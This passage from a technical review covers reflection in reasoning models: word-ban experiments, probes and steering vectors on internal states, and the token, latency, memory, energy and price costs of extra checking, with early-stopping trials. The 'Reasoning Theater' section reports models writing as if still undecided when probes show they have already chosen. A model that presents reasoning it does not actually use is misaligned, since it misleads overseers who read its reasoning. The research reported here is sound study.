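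The researchers drew up the list from words that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, used often on AIME 2025. It includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify", but also "but", "other", "now" and "any". The ban therefore affects a good deal of ordinary prose. These are the results for the three text models in the main test:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Change in tokens |
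|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% → 95.5% | 7,542 → 5,267 | −30% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | 14,142 → 11,907 | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | 15,240 → 10,548 | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% → 96.0% | 6,366 → 4,524 | −29% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% → 69.3% | 15,161 → 11,185 | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | 16,257 → 12,490 | −23% |
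| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% → 96.7% | 6,424 → 5,560 | −13% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% → 83.3% | 12,720 → 10,732 | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | 14,987 → 12,930 | −14% |

The token savings are consistent, though smaller for Qwen3-32B than the 27% to 51% reported in the paper's abstract. The changes in accuracy are mostly noise. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so five runs give 150 solutions, and chance can easily move the score by three or four points. The larger gains on AMC 2023 may have occurred because the ban shortened traces, letting more of them finish within the limit of 32,768 tokens. Traces that reached the limit were counted as wrong.

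The ban reduced accuracy more outside text-based mathematics. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which answers questions about images, generated about half as much text and lost 3.4 points of accuracy on average. On its hardest benchmark, its score fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. QvQ-72B-Preview, a larger image model, lost between 0.1 and 4.0 points while using 21% to 30% fewer tokens. The text models also became slightly less accurate on GPQA Diamond.

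#### Models trained by reinforcement learning and distilled models

Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B, which they class as trained by reinforcement learning, with three smaller Qwen3 models that they class as distilled. The ban affected both types about equally on AMC 2023. The distilled models' accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-32B's changed fairly little. The researchers conclude that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they copied, in which these words introduce the checks.

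That is plausible, but the distilled models have 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so size could also explain the result. Smaller models may have fewer other ways to solve hard problems under the ban. A better comparison would be between QwQ-32B and the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, because both began as Qwen2.5-32B. The main test also includes no models trained by zero-RL. According to Kou and colleagues, QwQ-32B and the Phi-4 reasoning models learned from written traces too, so the test compares training on traces alone with training on traces followed by reinforcement learning.

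#### What replaces the banned words

The ban removes certain words, but the model can still check its work using others. Wang and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-32B on an AMC problem. Without the ban, the model keeps writing that it will check again and works through essentially the same algebra five times. With the ban, it identifies one root as false, discards it and verifies the answer in both original equations, all in plain statements with no marker to introduce them. The researchers chose this single trace and did not count how often other phrases replaced the banned words.

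Kou and colleagues ran a milder version of the same test when they seeded a model with "Wait," because they didn't ban any words. As "Wait," disappeared during GRPO, the neutral opener "Next," became almost five times as common. The model may have kept checking silently, as in the AMC example, or it may have reached better answers with less checking.

### Reading the model's internal state

A check that the model doesn't write out should still leave a trace inside the network. At every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activations, which is used in computations at later layers and tokens. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the answer the model just reached is right.

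Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers of QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were right. They split each reasoning trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" began a new line of reasoning, had another model grade the answer in each piece, and trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of the piece. They report the probe's quality as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

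For the largest distilled Qwen model, the probe's AUC on AIME was above 0.9. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.84 on MATH but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. A simple linear probe often did nearly as well as a more complicated one, so the information is not hard to extract. Some of it is present before the answer appears. A tenth of the way through a piece, the probe for the Llama model was about 65% accurate, compared with 79% at its best.

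The theory of why reward can teach useful revision requires a model to have an internal signal of whether its answer is right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have this information but use it poorly, because they keep checking answers that the probe already rates as right. Rules that stop a trace when the probe rates an answer as very likely right build on this finding. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse, which suggests that training on long traces strengthens the signal. The comparison is loose, because that model's short responses contain only final answers.

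A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something simpler than correctness. If the hidden state reflected only how hard the question is, a probe could still score well above 0.5, because answers to hard questions are more often wrong. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question rules this out. A probe trained on grade-school problems transferred well to MATH, scoring 0.80, but poorly to logic puzzles, scoring only 0.56, so it had not learned a general signal of correctness.

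#### Does "wait" coincide with a change of mind?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict, at each point in a model's trace, which of four options it would finally choose, whether or not that option was correct. They studied R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, and on GPQA Diamond.

On the factual questions, the probe could often predict the final choice almost from the start, while the model was still writing as if it were undecided. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1-0528 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave one option a probability over 90% throughout. On GPQA Diamond, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved at about the same rate as that of a second model that read only the text, so the written reasoning appeared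 to help produce the answer on those questions.

The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark every step at which the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. For R1-0528 on the factual questions, 2.0% of steps contained such an event in traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. This twofold difference is much weaker than the abstract's claim that the events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Harder questions may also cause both the lower confidence and the marked events.

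The timing is even less clear. If "wait" reflects a change of mind, it should appear near a jump in the probe's estimate. On factual questions, R1-0528's reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump as elsewhere, but this was not the case on GPQA Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, the words tended to come before the jump, as if writing them had led to the change. The results also depended on the window size and the threshold for a jump, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that reconsiderations and jumps have no consistent step-by-step link.

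In individual traces, the text and the probe can still match closely. On a question about Python 3, R1-0528 at first favoured an answer that fits Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer passed 90%. At step 38 the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a new answer. So only some written reconsiderations accompany a change in the model's estimate that the probe can detect.

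In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the internals of four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with those of instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. In the instruction-tuned models, the separation between easy and hard problems became clearer in deeper layers, whereas in the distilled models it was clear in earlier layers and then blurred. They interpret the blurring as the model treating easy problems as harder and hard ones as easier, and connect it with overthinking.

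This interpretation goes well beyond the evidence. The two groups differ in everything that their fine-tuning changed, including a chatty style, and none of the distilled models was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The paper also argues that models with "aha moments" adjust their uncertainty to a problem's difficulty. As problems got harder, their uncertainty rose on Countdown but fell on knights-and-knaves puzzles, possibly because the models spent more of their text there repeating the given statements.

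### Steering and disabling

Probes only observe a model's internal states, so researchers test whether a state causes reconsideration by changing it. They can add a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's activations as it writes to push it towards a behaviour, or subtract the vector to push it away. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that, on 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking made two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 backtrack more often, and subtracting it made them backtrack less often.

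A vector of this kind can come from a model that doesn't backtrack. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), the researchers derived one vector from the activations of a base model and another from those of a reasoning model built on it. Both vectors triggered backtracking in the reasoning model about equally well, but neither did in the base model. The base model therefore already contained the internal pattern, and later training connected it to backtracking. The researchers suspect that the pattern represents something more abstract than backtracking, and that the two models use it differently.

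*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests a hybrid in which a base model writes every token, while a classifier derived from a reasoning model controls when to switch on vectors for particular kinds of reasoning. The researchers argue that if the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, training mainly taught the reasoning model when to use abilities the base model already had. This would fit the evidence that reflection exists before reinforcement learning, and the theory that reward improves the decision to try again.

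The division between "how" and "when" is less clean than the title suggests. The researchers fitted the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed. The vectors may therefore encode part of how the reasoning model reasons. The fitting may also explain why these vectors can produce reasoning behaviour in a base model when those in the other study could not.

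Steering also helps to explain the blind spot. Tsui computed the average difference between a model's activations after its own error and after the same error from a user. Shifting the activations at a single token towards those for user errors made Llama-3.1-8B correct its own errors more often, while a random shift of the same size generally had little effect. The same was true of Qwen2.5-7B on the two harder sets of questions. Adding "Wait" also made both models correct more errors but barely moved the activations in this direction, so there are at least two internal routes to self-correction.

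Strong edits can push a model into states it would not reach on its own. At the highest strength Tsui tried, Llama's accuracy on the simplest questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%, and the model sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn, as though its own answer had come from a user. Comparing an edit with a random shift of equal size helps check for such side effects, because any disturbance of that size may change the model's behavior. At the highest strength, a random shift also increased Qwen's corrections on the simplest questions.

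### When the word and the check come apart

Adding "Wait" led Qwen3-32B to correct most of the planted errors, yet banning that word and many others hardly affected the same model's accuracy in mathematics. Both results make sense if "Wait" is one way to start a check rather than the check itself. In its non-reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B rarely starts a check after an error of its own, so adding the word makes a large difference. In its reasoning mode, it can still start a check in other ways when those words are banned.

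The word "Wait" can also appear without the model checking its answer. In Wu's test, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time after the second "Wait", sometimes after writing that it would re-check.

Skipping the working lowers accuracy far more than banning the words does. Wang and colleagues compared their ban with a prompt meant to make the models skip their reasoning. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% under the ban and 25.3% when it skipped most of its working. QwQ-32B scored 71.3% and 46.7%, respectively. The long working therefore matters, but the prompt removes checking along with other reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checking contributes.

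In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1's recipe to train a model on Countdown. The trained model wrote out its attempts and judged each one in a very regular format, and the researchers looked for the parts of the network responsible for the judgement. Disabling as few as three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, stopped the model from verifying its answers. Removing this computation came closer to isolating the check than removing only a word for it. The researchers found similar components in the base model and in a general reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family.

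Answers are unusually easy to check in Countdown, and checking a proof or a long calculation probably involves much more of the network. Researchers still need to disable the attention heads used for checking in a general model trained by reinforcement learning, without restricting its vocabulary, and measure how many more problems it gets wrong. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in a second copy of the model would show how much of that increase comes from disabling heads in general.

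## What reflection costs in tokens, time, memory and money

When a model checks its work, it uses tokens whether or not the check changes anything. Commercial providers usually charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for the visible answer, even when they hide the reasoning. The user also waits while the model writes, and the provider must keep data about every token in memory until the response ends. The total cost of a model's reasoning is easy to measure, but few studies isolate the share that comes from reflection.

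### Why output is slow

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens at once. During decode, it writes the response one token at a time. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (its stored parameters) and the key-value cache from memory. The cache holds numbers that the model computed for each earlier token and needs to refer back to that token.

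Reading the model's weights from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. The technical notes *Memory-Bound Inference* give the example of Llama-2-7B, whose weights take up 14 GB. An NVIDIA H100 chip can read 3,350 GB a second, so it needs at least 4.2 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. One user can therefore get at most about 238 tokens a second, and almost all of the chip's capacity for arithmetic goes unused.

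Providers put that spare capacity to work by serving many users together, since one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. The caches don't combine in this way, because each user has a different one. The blog post *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) gives a lower bound on the time per token, which amounts to

t ≥ (W + B × n × k) / M

Here W is the size of the weights, B the number of users, n the number of tokens in each user's cache, k the cache memory per token, and M the rate at which the hardware reads memory. W is the larger term in a short conversation, but B × n × k can exceed it in a long reasoning trace, which slows output for everyone on the server.

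Prefill uses hardware much more efficiently than decoding because it reads the model's weights once for the whole prompt. This helps explain why input tokens cost less than output tokens. In February 2026, OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2.

A provider can also generate tokens faster by putting fewer users on each chip, but this raises the cost per token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates this trade-off for several well-known models. OpenAI, for example, has offered a fast mode for GPT-5.5 that generates tokens 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the price.

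If the provider hides the reasoning, and leaving aside time in a queue, the two waits that matter to a user are

time to first visible word = prefill time + reasoning tokens / speed

time to full answer = prefill time + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / speed

Published latency figures don't always measure either of these. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) defines latency per request as the total decoding time divided by the number of requests in the batch. If 100 users each wait 100 seconds for answers that the server generates in one batch, the latency per request is one second.

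### Memory for a long trace

The cache memory for each token is

k = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. The largest of DeepSeek's distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, has the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3 70B. Its published configuration has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, and each number normally takes 2 bytes. That gives

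k = 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about a third of a megabyte per token. A trace of 10,000 tokens needs 3.3 GB. As a check, the hardware site *InferBench* puts the cache for Llama 3 70B at 2.62 GB for 8,192 tokens, and the formula gives 2.68 GB. The model already economises here, since its 64 attention heads per layer share 8 sets of keys and values. Without sharing, the cache would be eight times as large.

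Suppose a provider runs this model on eight H100s with 80 GB each. The weights take 140 GB, which leaves 500 GB for caches, enough for about 152 users with 10,000 tokens each or 218 users with 7,000. The chips together read up to 26,800 GB a second, so for 100 users the lower bound on time per token gives:

| Tokens in each user's cache | Cache for 100 users | Minimum time per token | Maximum speed for each user |
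|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 GB | 6.4 ms | 155 tokens/s |
| 7,000 | 229 GB | 13.8 ms | 73 tokens/s |
| 10,000 | 328 GB | 17.5 ms | 57 tokens/s |

Real servers are slower, because they can't read memory at the full rate all the time and the chips have to exchange data.

Reflection after the first candidate answer requires more cache reading per token than earlier reasoning, because the cache is largest by then. *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that rereading a growing cache for every token adds a term to a response's total resource use that grows with the square of its length. If the last 30% of a trace comes after the first candidate answer, removing it would shrink the squared term to 0.7² = 0.49 of its size, so that 30% of the tokens accounts for 51% of the cache reading. The resources used to read the weights grow only in proportion to length. The last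 30% therefore takes between 30% and 51% of the provider's resources, although the user pays for it by the token.

### A worked case

Suppose a model writes 10,000 reasoning tokens per question, 30% of them after its first candidate answer. It generates 100 tokens a second, output costs $10 per million tokens, and the tokens after that answer raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. These are invented round numbers, but the 30% share and the 2.5-point gain are within the ranges that Kang and colleagues measured.

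The later text comes to 3,000 tokens, so it adds 30 seconds and 3 cents to every question. Most of the time it buys nothing. To get one extra right answer, the user has to pay for it on 1/0.025 = 40 questions:

tokens per extra right answer = reflection tokens / gain = 3,000 / 0.025 = 120,000

At $10 per million, that is $1.20.

Averaging the cost over the whole response hides how much more the later right answers cost. If the first 7,000 tokens cost 7 cents and reach 80% accuracy, each right answer costs 8.75 cents. If the last 3,000 tokens cost 3 cents and raise accuracy to 82.5%, each extra right answer costs $1.20, almost 14 times as much. That may still be worth paying to avoid a mistake in a contract, but less so for a trivia question.

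The result depends heavily on the gain. The same formula, applied to the benchmark averages of Kang and colleagues, gives about 49,000 tokens per extra right answer on Olympiad Bench, 54,000 on MATH-500, 129,000 on AIME 2025 and 556,000 on AIME 2024. At $10 per million tokens, an extra right answer costs from about 50 cents to more than $5. The two AIME figures are very rough because each set has only 30 problems.

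The calculation leaves out any errors that a model fixes before its first candidate answer. Including those corrections would require knowing how many tokens they use and how many wrong answers they prevent.

### All reasoning compared with reflection alone

Most published figures for reflection's overhead come from comparing a model that reasons at length with one that doesn't. In one of the cleaner comparisons, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with thinking on and off, changing nothing else. Turning thinking on raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and average token use from 1,943 to 8,728.

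Reasoning therefore added 24.1 points for 6,785 tokens, or about 28,000 tokens per extra right answer, less than a quarter of the 120,000 in the worked case. The comparison is loose because the worked case uses an invented model, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if most of the benefit comes from the reasoning up to the first answer. Long reasoning could be worthwhile as a whole, as the Qwen figures alone suggest, even if the last third of it is not.

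Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, made the same kind of comparison much more widely, with 27 model configurations and seven benchmarks. They score each pair with

Token Economy Score = accuracy gain in percentage points / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1, which is treated as breaking even. The Qwen model gained 24.1 points for 4.5 times the tokens, so it scores about 5.4.

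The average score was highest on AIME 2025 and above 1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It was low on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. Wani and colleagues argue that a task's structure matters more than its difficulty. Reasoning helps when each step limits the next, as in a calculation or a program, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. They also found that returns diminished when users asked for more reasoning effort.

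Their break-even point is a convention, and it suits reflection badly. In the worked case, reflection raises the token count from 7,000 to 10,000, a ratio of 1.43, so it scores 2.5/1.43 = 1.75 and counts as highly efficient. The score is high because the working before the reflection was already long. The ratio doesn't show that the user pays for 3,000 more tokens, so dollars or tokens per extra correct answer are a better guide.

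### Listed prices and actual bills

A buyer can't work out the cost of reasoning from a price list. The cost of a query is

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

and output tokens include the reasoning, whose length the buyer doesn't know in advance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight commercial models on the same 11,872 queries from nine benchmarks. These are their figures for five of the models, with the share of the bill that went on thinking worked out from them:

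| Model | Output price per million tokens | Thinking tokens | Total bill | Share for thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12 | 91.9 million | $1,169 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | 24.2 million | $768 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3 | 208.7 million | $643 | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | $14 | 34.1 million | $527 | 90% |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3 | 91.6 million | $290 | 95% |

Gemini 3 Flash's output price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more to run because it used six times as many thinking tokens. In the first version of a study by Chen and colleagues, from March 2026, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). The share rose to 32% in May, when they revised the study to cover twelve tasks, including work by agents.

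Thinking tokens account for most of these reversals. When the researchers set the price of thinking tokens to zero and ranked the models again, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 model pairs.

They also report that one model may use 900% more thinking tokens than another on the same query. The gap was wider in their own example, an AIME problem about a lottery, where GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both got the right answer by a similar method, but the Gemini response cost about 2.5 times as much. The published excerpts don't show how much of the difference came from checking, so it can't be attributed to reflection.

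The abstract gives too much attention to the most extreme reversal, a 28-fold difference in cost. That figure compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without extended thinking. The researchers cite a 6.2-fold gap between two models that both used thinking. The comparisons also don't account for accuracy, so more correct answers may justify part of a model's higher cost.

#### The same question at different prices

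The cost of answering the same question can vary widely between runs of the same model. Chen and colleagues ran AIME problems six times each on three models. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The ratio reached 9.7 on one problem for GPT-5 Mini but never exceeded about 2 for Gemini 3 Flash. This variation comes from random sampling, so even a perfect forecast of a question's average cost would often be far from the cost of a single response.

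Default settings add to the uncertainty. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that leaving out a request's reasoning settings affects models differently, even models from the same company.

Long reasoning can also erase open models' price advantage. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. The models it compared are now old, so the ratios may have changed.

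### Long reasoning on easy questions

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, researchers were already criticizing needless reasoning on simple sums in December 2024. More recent models still use many tokens on questions that need little working. Dividing each bill in the price-reversal study by the number of questions and the output price gives a rough count of output tokens per question. The count is slightly too high because the bills also include input.

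| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7,100 | 3,100 | 11,900 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,300 | 24,400 | 17,400 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,100 | 800 | 7,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 400 | 1,000 | 6,300 |

On SimpleQA, where each question has a single fact as its answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 7,000 tokens per question, some 18 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash used more tokens on MMLU-Pro than on competition mathematics. Some MMLU-Pro questions need calculation, but GPT-5.2 used only about 800 tokens per question there. Reasoning models therefore differ greatly in how many tokens they use on easy questions, and long reasoning on such questions is avoidable.

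#### Do larger models need fewer tokens?

A more capable model might be expected to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. The researchers made each task harder by lengthening the input, from 2 items to 500.

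Larger models solved longer problems. In addition, the success rate fell off roughly exponentially as lists got longer, on a scale of about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. To measure efficiency, Laber and colleagues looked only at right answers and fitted

average length = A × (n / n₀)^α

where n is the size of the problem and n₀ a fixed reference size. For finding an item in a list, α was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made the response 43% to 48% longer. If larger models were more concise, A should fall as the number of parameters rises. In most conditions it did not change consistently.

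The study found no good evidence that larger models are more concise, but it couldn't rule out a big difference in either direction. For the list task at the recommended temperature, it estimated that A varies with the number of parameters to the power −0.03, with a 95% credible interval from −0.32 to 0.25. The largest model has 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the interval allows it to use anywhere from 0.3 to 2.6 times as many tokens as the smallest.

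*When2Think* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. In its comparison, models with 32 billion parameters were more accurate than those with 7 billion and used fewer tokens, and the trend was similar among models distilled from R1. The two findings may be compatible if the small models waste most of their tokens on questions they get wrong. Laber and colleagues left those responses out of their measure of length, including any still unfinished after 75,000 tokens, although users pay for them too.

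Responses of the same length can also differ in cost. A 70-billion-parameter model reads about 47 times as much weight data per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it is the cheaper choice only if it is much more concise or right much more often.

*When2Think* also found that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning used more tokens than supervised models of the same size. This fits the idea that rewarding correct answers does little to discourage long reasoning, but the comparison doesn't separate the tokens used for reflection from the rest of the output.

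### Energy

For a batch of requests running without pauses, energy per token follows from power and speed:

energy per token = average power × time between tokens / users served at once

*WattGPU* (2026) multiplies power by time to estimate the energy used in this kind of uninterrupted work, but warns against doing so for a live service, where average power includes idle periods.

If each of the eight H100s draws 700 watts, together they draw 5,600 watts. With 100 users and 10,000 tokens in each cache, the server takes at least 17.5 milliseconds to generate each round of 100 tokens. This works out to about 1 joule per token, so the 3,000 tokens of reflection in the worked case would use about 0.8 watt-hours. If one user had the whole server, the same text would use about 25 watt-hours. These figures are calculated from ideal speeds rather than measured, and they leave out cooling and the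 rest of the server. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.8 watt-hours costs less than a hundredth of a cent, a tiny part of the 3 cents the user pays.

Energy per token can be a misleading measure of efficiency. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that a longer response spreads the fixed energy of a request over more tokens. Suppose processing the prompt takes 100 joules and each output token takes 1. A response of 1,000 tokens then uses 1.10 joules per token, and one of 10,000 tokens uses 1.01. The longer response looks more efficient but uses about nine times as much energy in total. A model that pads its answers with useless checks would therefore lower its energy per token, at least until the growing cache noticeably increased the energy each new token required.

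### Falling prices

The dollar amounts here will soon be out of date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

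If the price in the worked case fell 13-fold, an extra right answer would cost 9 cents after a year instead of $1.20. Many arguments about wasted tokens would then stop mattering for single questions. But the estimate tracks the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, which can fall because tokens get cheaper, because models use fewer of them, or because models are right the first time. Some of the decline may therefore come from cutting reflection.

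The decline is also uneven. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. Users who always want the best model may see no decline, since OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at about twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a chip shortage would raise the price of frontier models further, while ordinary users moved to smaller, cheaper ones.

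Cheaper tokens don't by themselves make the model write faster. At 100 tokens a second, 3,000 tokens take 30 seconds whatever they cost.

### Interactive use, batch work and agents

For someone sitting in front of a screen, that wait usually costs more than the tokens. In the worked case, one extra right answer takes 40 questions, each with 30 seconds of added waiting, or 20 minutes in total. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour and they do nothing else while waiting, that comes to $10, about eight times the price of the tokens. The wait is still worthwhile for a user who would lose an hour to a wrong answer.

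In batch work, such as labelling a million documents overnight, nobody is waiting for an answer, so the price of the tokens matters most. A million questions would cost an extra $30,000 and yield 25,000 more right answers. The variation between repeated runs mostly averages out. Chen and colleagues found that repeats of a question varied by an average of about 29% around their mean. At that rate, the total for 1,000 similar questions would vary by only about 1%.

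Large, steady workloads may also be cheaper on the user's own hardware. Wani and colleagues estimate that a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips costs $0.00633 a second over five years. If it generated 5,000 tokens a second, a million tokens would cost $1.27, and an extra right answer in the worked case would cost 15 cents. These costs hold only if the owner keeps the server busy day and night. The researchers work for Lenovo, which sells such servers.

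Agents, which carry out a task over many steps and often use tools, are now the most important case. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), long tasks with many turns dominate the traffic that providers serve. Delays add up when each step must wait for the previous one. An agent that takes 20 steps and reflects for 30 seconds at each would take 10 minutes longer and cost 60 cents more per task.

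Reflection may be better value on a 20-step task than on a single question. Suppose every step has to succeed, and reflection raises the chance of success at each step from 95% to 97.5% and the cost per step from 7 cents to 10. The chance of completing the task then rises from 36% to 60%. An attempt costs $2.00 instead of $1.40, but the average cost per completed task falls from $3.91 to $3.32. On a single question with the same accuracy and costs as one step, reflection would raise the average cost per right answer from 7.4 cents to 10.3.

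The advantage shrinks if the agent can recover from a bad step later. A coding agent that runs its program and sees an error message gets information that rereading would not give it, and running the program may take fewer resources than generating 3,000 tokens of reflection. But the agent then has to spend further turns repairing the failed step. Chen and colleagues found that one model can take ten times as many turns as another on the same task, so a study of reflection in agents would have to count the turns reflection saves as well as the tokens it adds.

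## Trials of cheaper reasoning

Developers have tried to reduce the tokens and time that reasoning takes by stopping traces early, by training models to write less or reflect better, and by letting users choose how much a model reasons. Most trials of these methods count tokens, but few measure how long the answers take.

### Stopping at a candidate answer

Kang and colleagues based a stopping rule on their finding that most reflection is confirmatory. The rule uses two classifiers, each fine-tuned from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The question classifier predicts from the problem alone whether reflection is likely to correct a wrong answer. The line classifier checks each line of the trace as it appears for a candidate answer. The software ends the reasoning at the third candidate answer if the question classifier predicts that a correction is likely, and at the first if it doesn't.

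They tested the rule on Qwen3-8B. The last column below divides the tokens saved by the accuracy lost.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Change in tokens | Tokens saved per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% → 79.6% | 18,962 → 14,869 | −22% | 164,000 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% → 65.8% | 22,998 → 18,014 | −22% | 100,000 |
| AMC | 93.0% → 89.4% | 13,279 → 8,756 | −34% | 126,000 |
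| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% → 78.4% | 14,633 → 11,835 | −19% | 155,000 |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% → 96.0% | 5,755 → 3,593 | −38% | 154,000 |
| Average | 84.7% → 81.8% | 15,125 → 11,414 | −24.5% | 128,000 |

The accuracy loss of within 2.9% given in the abstract is an average, and the losses on AMC and AIME 2025 were larger. At $10 per million tokens, the early-stopping rule saves about $1.28 for each right answer lost, which is roughly the $1.20 that reflection cost per extra right answer in the worked case. Letting the model continue is worthwhile for anyone who values a right answer at more than about $1.28.

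Cutting reasoning can reduce accuracy on easy problems too. On MATH-500, the share of wrong answers rose from 2.6% to 4.0%, an increase of about half. Accuracy also falls faster as more tokens are cut. With other thresholds for the classifiers, cutting 12.0% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 1 point, and cutting 40.7% lowered it by 8.1 points.

The trial tested one model, and only on mathematics. It counted the main model's tokens but not the computation used to run the classifier on every line.

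### Stopping when trial answers agree

Other rules interrupt the model at intervals and ask what it would answer now. Suppose a model would normally reason for 6,000 tokens, and the rule is to stop once three trial answers in a row agree:

1. Let the model write 1,000 tokens of reasoning.
2. Copy the trace, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and let the model write a trial answer of up to 20 tokens.
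3. If the last three trial answers match, end the reasoning here and let the model write its full answer.
4. Otherwise, discard the copy, return to the original trace and repeat from step 1.

| Reasoning so far | Trial answer | Matching answers in a row | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 12 | 1 | continue |
| 2,000 tokens | 18 | 1 | continue |
| 3,000 tokens | 18 | 2 | continue |
| 4,000 tokens | 18 | 3 | stop |

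The model has written 4,000 tokens of reasoning and 80 of trial answers, 32% fewer than in the full trace. But if it would have found a mistake at 5,000 tokens and changed its answer to 20, the rule has made it stop with a wrong answer. The method also depends on short answers. If the task were to write a program, each trial answer might take 1,000 tokens, and four of them would bring the total to 8,000, more than the full trace.

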